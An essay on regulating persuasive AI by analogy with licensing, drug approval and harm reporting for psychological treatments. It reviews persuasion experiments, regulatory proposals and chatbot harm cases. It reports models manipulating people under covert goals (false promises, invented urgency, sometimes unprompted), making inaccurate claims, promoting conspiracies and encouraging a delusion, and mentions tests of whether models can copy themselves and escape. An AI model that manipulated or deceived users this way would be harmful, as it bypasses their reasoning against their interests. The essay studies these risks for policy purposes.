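# Licensing, ethics review and harm reporting for psychological treatments as a model for regulating persuasive AI

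## Treatments that change minds and the rules they face

Psychotherapy, psychiatric drugs and behaviour-change programmes are meant to change how a person thinks, feels or acts, and governments and professions have regulated them for decades. Depending on the intervention, a therapist needs a licence, a manufacturer has to show that a drug works before selling it, a research team needs approval from an independent committee before enrolling anyone, and somebody collects reports of harm afterwards. Persuasive AI, meaning an AI system that can measurably change people's beliefs or behaviour through what it says, mostly operates without these controls. Which of the existing rules, if any, would suit it depends on what each rule does and what it assumes about the person being influenced.

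In psychotherapy, a trained person treats a client through conversation, usually over weeks or months. The client consents at the start and can stop coming. In the United States, state licensing boards decide who may practise and can suspend a therapist after a complaint, while bodies such as the American Psychological Association set ethical standards for their members. Regulators generally don't review the treatment itself beforehand. A licensed therapist can try a technique the day after reading about it, and the board will probably hear of it only if somebody complains.

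A company develops a psychiatric drug, a doctor prescribes it and the patient agrees to take it, though the law allows treatment without consent in some psychiatric emergencies, with separate safeguards. The main check comes before a doctor can prescribe the drug. To test a drug on people, a US manufacturer must first file an application containing the study design, animal test results, the lead investigator's qualifications and an ethics board's approval, according to *Premarket assessment*, part of the AI Now Institute's research on what AI policy can learn from medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later decides from the trial results whether the company may sell the drug. The burden of proof is on the company, an approach that the institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* recommends to AI policymakers.

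Trials of behaviour-change programmes test, for example, whether a series of text messages gets people to stop smoking. An ethics committee checks the plan before anyone enrols, participants consent to the study, and researchers deliver the programme. Experiments on AI persuasion can be run in a similar way. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies by Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed public policy, finance or health with a model that was pursuing a covert goal. An internal review board chaired by independent academics supervised the work, and afterwards participants watched a debriefing video and took a compulsory quiz to show that they had understood it. Such a committee has authority over the study but little beyond it, so a company that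 later sells the same programme to the public does not usually need the committee's permission.

The rules apply to different things, such as practitioners, products and research, so one intervention can fall under several of them or none. A course of messages designed to make people drink less is an example. If a psychologist delivers it in her clinic, her practitioner licence governs it. This licence is a state permission that can be withdrawn, and the activity is illegal without it. If a company sells the course as an app that treats alcohol dependence, the app may need product approval, which is a regulator's permission to sell it after reviewing evidence of benefits and harms. This depends largely on the intended use, meaning the purpose the maker claims. A university that tries the messages on volunteers needs ethics review. An employer who emails the same messages to staff may need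 none of these.

Other rules deal with harm. Once a drug is on sale, clinicians, patients and firms report the adverse events they notice, a process called spontaneous reporting. Adverse events are unwanted medical occurrences during treatment, whether or not the treatment caused them. Regulators and researchers can also conduct active surveillance by searching the records of a known group of users. If a danger emerges, the regulator can require a warning or restrict distribution to certified people or places under set conditions.

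A conversational AI system falls partly under each of these headings. It talks like a practitioner, a company releases it as a product, and the company can vary its behaviour and observe the effect, much as an experimenter would. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman argues that the bodies that already assess drugs and psychotherapy should also assess AI interventions, and should look for suicide, provoked psychosis and worsening depression. His argument concerns AI in mental health care, where there is a patient and a condition to treat, and it applies less easily to a system that sells pensions or argues about immigration.

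### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

Regulators need a firmer definition of "manipulation" than the everyday one, which is often just persuasion that the speaker dislikes. The DeepMind paper by Akbulut and colleagues provides one. It defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, with its goals in the open, and it succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is a type of manipulation. Coercion, which forcibly narrows someone's options, and nudging, which rearranges how a choice is presented, are separate categories.

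A chatbot that recommends a savings account is using rational persuasion if it states the interest rate and fees and discloses that the bank is paying for the recommendation. It is manipulating the customer if it invents a deadline to stop them from comparing offers, even if the account is the best on the market.

The invented deadline also shows why the paper separates two kinds of harm. Process harm is the bypassing of reason itself, and by this definition every manipulation involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt also changes the person's belief or behaviour in a way that goes against their own interest. The customer suffers process harm as soon as the chatbot lies to her, but she suffers outcome harm only if she opens the account and it is bad for her.

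Law can target manipulative methods (process harm) or their results (outcome harm). Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so it targets outcome harm. Akbulut and colleagues think this is too narrow for testing before release, because at that stage a developer can observe what a model does but not what later happens to its users. They measure process harm by how often the model uses manipulative cues, and use changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. They had hoped that the frequency of cues might predict these changes, but it did not do so consistently.

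The scheme explicitly leaves open when rational persuasion causes harm. A well-evidenced case for a risky investment does not bypass a person's reason, but it may still ruin someone who cannot afford to lose the money. Medicine handles the comparable case better because drug regulators ask about side effects whether or not the manufacturer was honest.

### Proposals to regulate AI like medicine

The idea of regulating algorithms like drugs predates persuasive chatbots. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Justice Department, proposed a federal agency that would have to approve certain algorithms before anyone could sell or distribute them. Developers would have to show that an algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use and that adequate measures would prevent harmful misuse. Tutt argued for a central regulator because only experts can judge such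 systems, responsibility for their harms is hard to trace, and some of those harms could be grave.

Tutt argued mostly from the history of drug regulation. The first federal drug law, of 1906, dealt with purity and labelling. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing it for toxicity, and more than a hundred people died, most of them children. The next year, Congress gave the FDA power to review drugs before sale. Thalidomide, a sedative, later caused severe birth defects in thousands of children worldwide. The FDA had held up its approval, but the American manufacturer had already handed out tens of thousands of doses, because the 1938 law let doctors try new drugs on patients as long as they called it an experiment. Congress tightened the rules again. Tutt advised setting up an agency for algorithms before they caused similar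 disasters.

The argument is good for the systems he had in mind, which drove cars, assisted surgeons and ran power grids, but it is weaker for persuasion. Poisoned children are visible casualties, whereas someone talked into something by a machine may look exactly like someone who changed their mind on their own. Persuasive AI may therefore never cause a disaster recognisable enough to make a legislature act.

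In *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials*, an essay reposted by the Information Professionals Association, Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell sought to protect people's "cognitive autonomy". They complained that ordinary software tests establish only that the code runs as its authors expect, which they compared to checking a drug for contaminants without testing its active ingredients. In persuasive AI, the equivalent of the active ingredient is the effect on the listener.

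The proposal reached a much larger audience in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that licensed AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licences. In the same testimony, reprinted in the AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency?*, he also called for independent audits and for safety tests before deployment, such as testing whether a model can copy itself and escape. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson soon objected in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, warning that licensing, together with the other controls then under discussion, would bring technological stagnation and make America lose its lead.

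Two research institutes then examined the FDA model in detail and disagreed about where to apply it. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute drew on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. It compared foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products run, with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest risk category. It recommended an approval gate for the foundation models themselves and a second gate for high-risk applications. It acknowledged that compliance costs could favour large companies, that regulators might depend too heavily on industry expertise, and that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow contexts, which general-purpose models lack.

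The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and takes no position on whether to create an agency. It argues that FDA-style review works best for particular applications, where someone can say what the product is for and test whether it works, and that nobody can list a foundation model's possible harms in advance. Daniel Barron, a contributor to the American Academy's collection, likens regulating AI as a whole to regulating "drugs" as a single category. Reviewing each application seems the better approach for persuasion, since the same model can coach a smoker to quit and sell him cigarettes. But this approach leaves a gap when no one has declared what a model is for.

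Meanwhile, political support fell away. By July 2024, AI Now considered any enforcement before release a distant prospect. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for the American lead. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* contrasts this with his earlier testimony.

The comparison with drugs returned in 2026, largely because of fears about hacking. In May Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order under which models that might create vulnerabilities would be released only after being proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The oversight that followed was less formal. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, under government pressure, at first limited its GPT-5.6 models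 to selected partners, then released them generally in July after what it called a green light. Officials also reviewed its later model Astra. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that this process was voluntary and that the White House did not plan to publish the framework behind it.

By then, finance was competing with medicine as the template for regulating AI. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of deployment in the United States. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the tests would cover dangerous cyber,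 biological and deceptive capabilities. Deception is close to manipulation, but a test for deception would not necessarily measure whether a model can change its users' minds.

In September the White House settled for a voluntary four-point accord on internal controls and independent audits, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as continued self-regulation. In December six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The drug model still has advocates, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has called for an approval system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). But no federal law requires anyone to evaluate a model's risks before release, as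 the Future of Life Institute notes in its proposal for compulsory testing, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*.

### Who agrees, and whose interest counts

A sedative acts directly on the brain without giving the patient reasons, yet nobody calls it manipulation when the patient has chosen to take it. Bypassing someone's reasoning seems tolerable when that person has thought about it and agreed beforehand. The first large difference between treatment and persuasive AI is that the target of persuasion may have had no chance to do this.

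Because a patient knows she is being treated, she can still refuse to go on after signing the consent form, connect a new symptom with a new pill, or complain to a licensing board. Someone who chats with a friendly AI assistant about retirement may not realise that it is steering him towards a particular fund. He cannot withdraw from persuasion he has not noticed, and if he loses money he has no reason to report the assistant.

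Makers can give users some of the knowledge they lack. Alison Darcy, writing about the mental health chatbot Woebot in the American Academy's collection, says that her company had it announce repeatedly that it was a robot, that it was not a crisis service and that no human was reading along. She regards even small misunderstandings about the service as a safety problem. But users who know they are talking to a machine don't necessarily know what its operator wants, and in the DeepMind experiments the researchers concealed that goal.

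The second difference is who benefits. A doctor treats for the patient's good, and a drug regulator weighs benefits and harms that fall largely on the same people. With persuasion, the benefits and harms can fall on different people. AI Now distinguishes the users of an AI system, who procure it, from its subjects, on whom they use it, and observes that the users often hold more power. A political campaign that deploys a chatbot is a user, and the voters are subjects. Proof of efficacy protects patients from useless drugs, but here it would show the campaign that the chatbot moves votes, and a better test result might mean a greater risk to the voters.

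Kleinman writes that health care has repeatedly used new technology for profit, and that the mental health field has seen plenty of corruption. Professional duties and approval rules exist partly because practitioners and manufacturers do not reliably put patients first. That is some reason to think similar duties could help in other fields.

The two differences do not always go together. A smoker who signs up with an AI coach to quit has agreed to the persuasion and stands to gain from it, much like a patient. A health agency that covertly steered people towards vaccination might serve their interests without their agreement. A companion chatbot is an AI system designed for continuing social or emotional conversation. Its users choose to talk to it, but the company may earn more the longer they talk, whether or not they benefit, and a rule that required only consent would allow this.

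## How strongly AI systems persuade and what harm is documented

Nearly all the evidence on AI persuasion comes from one type of experiment. Researchers pay people online to give an opinion, let some of them talk to a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and then ask for their opinion again. A control group reads something else or chats about a neutral subject, and the difference between the groups is the effect. Many results are reported in points on a scale from 0 to 100. An effect of ten means that the average answer moved by ten points, not that one person in ten changed sides. These experiments can show that a conversation changed people's answers, but rarely whether the change harmed anyone.

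### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, and several universities. It included three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants talked to a model for nine minutes on average, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes the same study but gives the number of participants as more than 42,000.

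A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinion by about 7 points, while a conversation with the same model moved it by 10.5, or 52% more. For GPT-4o, an older model, conversation had a 41% advantage. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but a gap of about three points is much easier to detect in a sample as large as AISI's. A month after people had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

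Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. They differed only in their post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large amount of text.

The team then post-trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This added 2.3 points on average for Meta's Llama models. The smallest of them rose from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The commercial models gained much less from the same procedure, about 0.6 points. Llama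 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without the developer's involvement. A campaign or a fraudster with modest means could therefore build a persuader about as good as a leading company's product of the year before.

Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave models the participant's own explanation of their views, and in some versions their age, gender and party as well, but this added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. Akbulut and colleagues note, however, that messages tailored to a psychological profile did work better in an earlier experiment by Matz and colleagues, and suggest that the two teams may have defined personalisation differently.

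An instruction to use facts and evidence helped most, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

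Many of the extra claims were wrong. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the share fell from 78% to 62% when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every setting at its most persuasive would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

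The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models persuasive. When told to fabricate information, a large Llama model made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that packs in facts eventually runs out of reliable ones. If so, a regulator could remove many of the errors by requiring accuracy, but most of the persuasive power would remain.

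How much a requirement to be accurate limits an AI's persuasiveness probably depends on the subject, since a tax policy has true facts on both sides and a false conspiracy theory has very few in its favor. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could shift belief substantially in either direction, and truth gave no consistent advantage. People rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative than the one that debunked it. But instructing the models to give only accurate information sharply reduced their ability to promote conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every time. Correcting the false claims afterwards also undid the effect. These results are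 encouraging because both remedies are easy to apply, but people who run an open-weight model and write their own instructions don't have to use either.

### Chatbots against campaigns and experts

Political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on experiments by Lin and colleagues. Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that backed either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 or 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the gain remained a month later. The chatbots persuaded opponents of their candidate more than existing supporters.

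Similar experiments before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections gave comparable results. In a Massachusetts experiment on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits, presumably because most voters' opinions about psychedelics are less settled than their opinions about Trump. In all three countries, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-wing candidates, despite instructions to stick to facts. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), so surprise can't explain the results.

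Lin and colleagues took their figures for advertising from other people's studies. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested an advertisement directly. In August 2025 they assigned participants at random to a chatbot, a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds or an unrelated video. The subject was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. (These are shares of people, so they can't be set beside AISI's points on a scale.)

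On a second issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault left the campaign video blank, so Chen and colleagues estimated the video's effect from an earlier experiment, adjusting for differences between the two samples. The estimate was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The immigration result is more reliable, but it still compares a clip of under a minute with a chat in which the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words, so some of the advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer.

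A second experiment in November 2025, with 6,157 people and no advertisement, had newer models argue against each participant's existing view. Relative to the control group, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 18.7% of people, GPT-5 15.6%, Google's Gemini 3 14.7% and xAI's Grok 4 11.8%. Claude also ranked first and Grok last overall in August, though the margins of error on the pooled November figures are wide. A model declined to argue its assigned side in only one of the second experiment's conversations.

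Chen and colleagues could not reproduce AISI's finding about facts. The same instruction to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect nearly in half, from 20.4 points to 11. They also rated 4,790 conversations for persuasive techniques. Citing sources and numbers was unrelated to attitude change, while suggesting concrete action, such as phoning a state representative, was associated with larger changes. The link with suggested actions is only a correlation, and chatbots may well make such suggestions mainly to people who are already being persuaded. Still, it would be unwise for a rule to assume that dense factual argument is the only technique that matters.

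*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), another AISI study, set AI models a harder test than a video by comparing them with champion debaters and professional political canvassers. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models moved opinion about five points further than the human experts did, according to Tadepalli (2026) in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. They also raised nearly three times as much money for charity as the canvassers. A 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies, which Tadepalli cites, had found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average.

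The format favored the AI systems because all the exchanges were in text, where a model can produce a page of argument in seconds, and the humans were trying to persuade strangers. The researchers caution that AI may not be more persuasive than friends, doctors and others whom the listener already trusts.

### Changing minds and changing behaviour

A regulator would mostly care about what people do, such as how they vote, what they buy or whether they stop taking a medicine. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both behaviour and opinion in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A model talked to each participant for about seven minutes about one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The researchers told the model to win a signature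 without revealing that it was trying to. The control group chatted about something neutral, such as recycling. Everyone could then sign by entering a name and email address on the petition's page, and the researchers counted only people who completed every step.

In the first experiment, the conversation raised the petition's signing rate by 12.8 percentage points. Participants also gave about eight pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and were 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with it when they could have switched to another charity. In the second experiment, which used newer models and different persuasion strategies, the signing rate rose by 19.7 points. These effects match or exceed many from face-to-face canvassing and messaging campaigns, but studies of those campaigns vary so much that the comparison is rough.

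Earlier research had measured changes in opinion, but in these experiments larger changes in opinion did not reliably come with more signatures. Across the first experiment's 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none. Across the second experiment's eight strategies, it was 0.18. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies was the best for getting signatures, at 23.7 points.

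Both correlations compare conditions, not people, so they don't show that the participants who signed were different from those who changed their minds. With only eight strategies, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. All eight strategies also worked about equally well on behaviour, which left little variation for anything to correlate with. The data do, however, rule out the assumption behind most of the literature that a ranking of models or techniques by their effect on opinion can simply be carried over to behaviour.

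A further analysis suggests why the effects on opinion and signing differed. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. An opponent may move from strong to mild disagreement and still refuse to sign, while a supporter may sign without any change in opinion because the chatbot talked her out of putting it off. Political scientists call changing people's opinions persuasion and getting supporters to act mobilisation. The control group had the same opportunity to sign, so the offer alone doesn't explain the difference. The researchers checked that the pattern did not arise merely because supporters were already at the top of the opinion scale, but they had not planned the analysis in advance, and it needs repeating.

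If this finding holds up, it changes what regulators should worry about, because opinion now looks like a poor surrogate endpoint, the term in drug trials for a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. The finding also makes some of the behavioural effect less alarming, since a person who signs a petition she already agrees with has hardly acted against her own interest. But in an election that depends on turnout, mobilising one side could matter more than converting the other. Signing a petition takes little effort, and nobody has shown that seven minutes with a chatbot would change whether someone gets vaccinated.

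### Hidden goals and manipulative cues

The experiments so far measured persuasion of any kind, honest or not, but the nine Google DeepMind studies looked separately for manipulation. One group of participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro after it had been instructed to use specific manipulative cues to pursue a covert goal. A second group talked to the model when it had the same kind of goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A third group read cards with one-sided information. Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to search the conversations about public policy for eight cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and invented urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. A model that a company instructs to sell something may therefore use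 some manipulation even if the instructions never mention it.

In public policy, both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards did, and the version instructed to manipulate was not clearly more effective than the other. Appeals to fear and guilt, which were among the most common cues, were associated with less belief change, while disparaging an opposing group was associated with more. No cue was significantly associated with what participants did afterwards. A developer could therefore pass a test that counts cues by training a model to stop appealing to fear, without making it less influential.

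The model had its largest effects in finance, where participants divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and its smallest in health, where they chose between two fictitious supplements. In one health comparison, the model without manipulative instructions strengthened people's beliefs less often than the cards did. Gemini's built-in caution about health may have made it dull, and participants found it more repetitive on that subject. But the health cards, which were presented as reviews from focus groups, were also unusually convincing, and this may explain part of the difference.

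Participants in India also differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, whereas British and American participants mostly resembled each other. On health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves to an action even though their beliefs strengthened less often, so changes in opinion and behaviour again did not match. Testing a model's financial advice in Britain would therefore be of little use in predicting the effects of its health advice in India.

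None of this involved real losses, because it would be unethical to ruin participants. The shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) came closer to ordinary commerce. People chose a book from a selection that included sponsored ones. About 22% picked a sponsored book from search results, and about 27% did when a chatbot displayed the sponsored books without promoting them, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot actively promoted them, 61.2% picked one. More than half still did when warned at the start that the chatbot would promote certain products.

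Instructing the chatbot to conceal its persuasion cut the figure to 40.7%, perhaps because a chatbot that has to be subtle can't push as hard, but this was still well above the rate for display alone. Participants enjoyed the chat more than the search page but were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to read it. AISI's comparison with human experts cites earlier evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effect either. Requiring disclosure may still be worthwhile because it lets people decide whether to have the conversation, but on this evidence it does little to protect those who go ahead.

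### Whether anyone would listen

Sceptics accept most of these results but doubt that they matter much outside the laboratory. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Researchers pay participants for their attention, but a voter outside the study can close the chat or never open it, and will also hear the other side's arguments.

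In AISI's comparison with human experts, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers acknowledge that few people outside a paid survey would talk for that long. They add that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is, so a mediocre message can persuade more people than a brilliant one if its audience is much larger. The cost savings from AI look useful but not dramatic. Simon quotes an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for conventional methods.

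Tadepalli goes further and says that the effects have not appeared in the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. When AISI published the largest study, it also wrote that there was little evidence of malicious AI persuasion at scale. This counts against the more dramatic predictions, but it is weaker evidence against smaller effects, because a shift of a point or two in an election has many possible causes. Researchers have also had few chances to measure AI persuasion on people who had not signed up for a study, apart from an unauthorised experiment on Reddit.

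Participants in the AISI experiments, however, could stop after two exchanges and still collect their full fee, yet they went on for seven on average. People who have already come to take a survey are unusually willing to take part, but these participants evidently didn't find it a chore to argue about politics with an AI.

The sceptics' argument about scarce attention applies best to political campaigns, which have to find listeners. It applies much less to a company whose chatbot people already consult about what to buy, or to a companion chatbot whose users come back every evening, because both already have people's attention without paying for it.

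### Harm in long conversations

The most serious reports concern people who talked to a chatbot for weeks or months, usually when no one had told it to persuade them. The worry is that the chatbot went along with what a vulnerable person already believed or intended. The experiments last minutes, so they provide little evidence about this, and Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the contexts that still need study.

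In 2025 the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues in California published the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. They had her chat logs, in which the chatbot assured her that she was not crazy. She had also been taking a prescribed stimulant and sleeping too little, both of which can contribute to psychosis. The logs establish that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, but not that she would have stayed well without it. People with psychosis built delusions around radio and television before chatbots existed. A single case also has no comparison group and can't show how common such episodes are.

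The evidence on deaths comes mainly from lawsuits, in which each side presents the evidence that helps its case. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that the company designed its chatbots in a way that made him dependent on them. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no trial to decide whether the product caused his death. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

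No one disputes that the two boys talked to chatbots at length before they died, and a court can read the surviving messages, but there is dispute over whether the chatbots caused the deaths. A teenager may turn to a chatbot because he is already in despair, and if he then dies, the logs alone aren't enough to establish what would have happened had it answered differently. Companies' estimates of how many users show signs of distress have the same limitation, because they count distressed users without identifying what caused the distress.

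## Deciding which AI systems the rules cover

Any rule on persuasive AI needs a trigger, a fact about a system that brings it under the rule. Lawmakers and companies have tried four: the system's name, what its maker claims it is for, what it does in conversation, and the measured strength of its effect on people. A company can quickly change a name or an advertising claim, while changing what a chatbot does takes more work. But a regulator can read advertisements more easily than it can establish what a chatbot does.

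Most of the experience so far comes from the American states. Legislators in 37 of them introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

### Names and titles

The simplest trigger for coverage is a protected title, a job title that only registered people may lawfully use. Similarly, Tennessee's 2026 law prohibits anyone from developing or deploying an AI system that advertises or represents itself as a qualified mental health professional, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). California has extended an existing ban on impersonating health care professionals to AI, as *Lawmakers advance new limits on mental health chatbots* reports.

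The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits a company from stating or implying that its system can provide professional mental health care, or that any "component, feature, avatar or embodiment" of it is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation. The word "avatar" matters because users of services such as Character.AI write their own characters, including psychiatrists. But where the chatbot itself makes the claim, the company is liable only if it "knowingly" caused or programmed the chatbot to do so, and the company could argue that it did not know what a user's character would say.

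Pennsylvania has taken action against the same conduct without passing an AI law. Quartz (2026) reports that Pennsylvania and Texas relied on decades-old medical licensing and consumer protection rules. In its case against Character.AI, Pennsylvania alleges that a character on the service presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist, and that this amounts to practising medicine without a licence. If a court agrees, every state with a medical licensing law already has some power over chatbots that pose as doctors.

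A company can escape a rule on protected titles by calling the same chatbot a coach, a guide or a friend, without changing any of its conversations. Title rules are still worth having because they stop companies from misleading users into believing they are talking to a qualified, accountable professional. But these rules don't protect voters or shoppers, since nobody needs a protected title to argue for a candidate or recommend a book.

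### Intended use and the wellness exemption

In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. Regulators infer that intention largely from labels, advertisements and other public statements. In 2016 Congress excluded from the definition of a device software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce device rules for low-risk general wellness products. An app that claims to treat depression therefore needs FDA oversight, while an app that offers to help with everyday stress usually doesn't, even if both deliver the same exercises in the same words.

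The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, regulates the second app relatively lightly as consumer technology. In *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026) describe how this split affected Woebot, a therapy chatbot that once operated in more than 120 countries. Woebot shut down while seeking FDA approval, partly because the FDA had not worked out how to regulate such a system and partly because Woebot was competing with newer chatbots that never applied. So a company that makes a medical claim and tries to prove it takes on burdens that a competitor with vaguer claims avoids.

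European law has a similar weak point. *The therapeutic caveat*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that European regulators judge a device's intended purpose from its label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. Makers decide whether their product is a device and which risk class it belongs to, and in the lowest class they certify it themselves. According to the essay, therapy software is highly unlikely to qualify for that class, because a specific rule on software places it in a higher one. The essay recommends that makers file a statement of which persuasive methods they use and why the treatment needs them. This would help regulators, but only companies that admit to offering treatment would file one.

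Cooper and colleagues studied what responsible design means for non-clinical chatbots. They interviewed 24 experts in technology, policy, ethics and clinical care, and read more than 100 policy documents. Comparing chatbots to products on a pharmacy shelf made sense to all the early interviewees. Some chatbots resemble over-the-counter drugs, because they guarantee relief for people with a specific condition. Others resemble nutritional supplements, because they promise generally healthy people some improvement but guarantee almost nothing.

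The experts put safety, effectiveness and equal access first for a drug-like chatbot. With a supplement-like chatbot, they cared less about whether it worked than about whether people used it too much or it kept them away from a psychiatrist or their friends. One clinician noted that a therapy bot might worsen obsessive thinking in someone with undiagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder.

A supplement has fixed contents, but a chatbot's behaviour depends partly on how it handles each conversation, so the researchers added two comparisons with services. A primary care provider must make sure a treatment reaches the patient properly or refer the patient elsewhere, whereas a yoga instructor teaches something with proven benefits but guarantees no result. Most of the experts thought a responsible chatbot should work like the primary care provider. They disagreed about whether a supplement-like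 chatbot with few benefits and few risks was acceptable.

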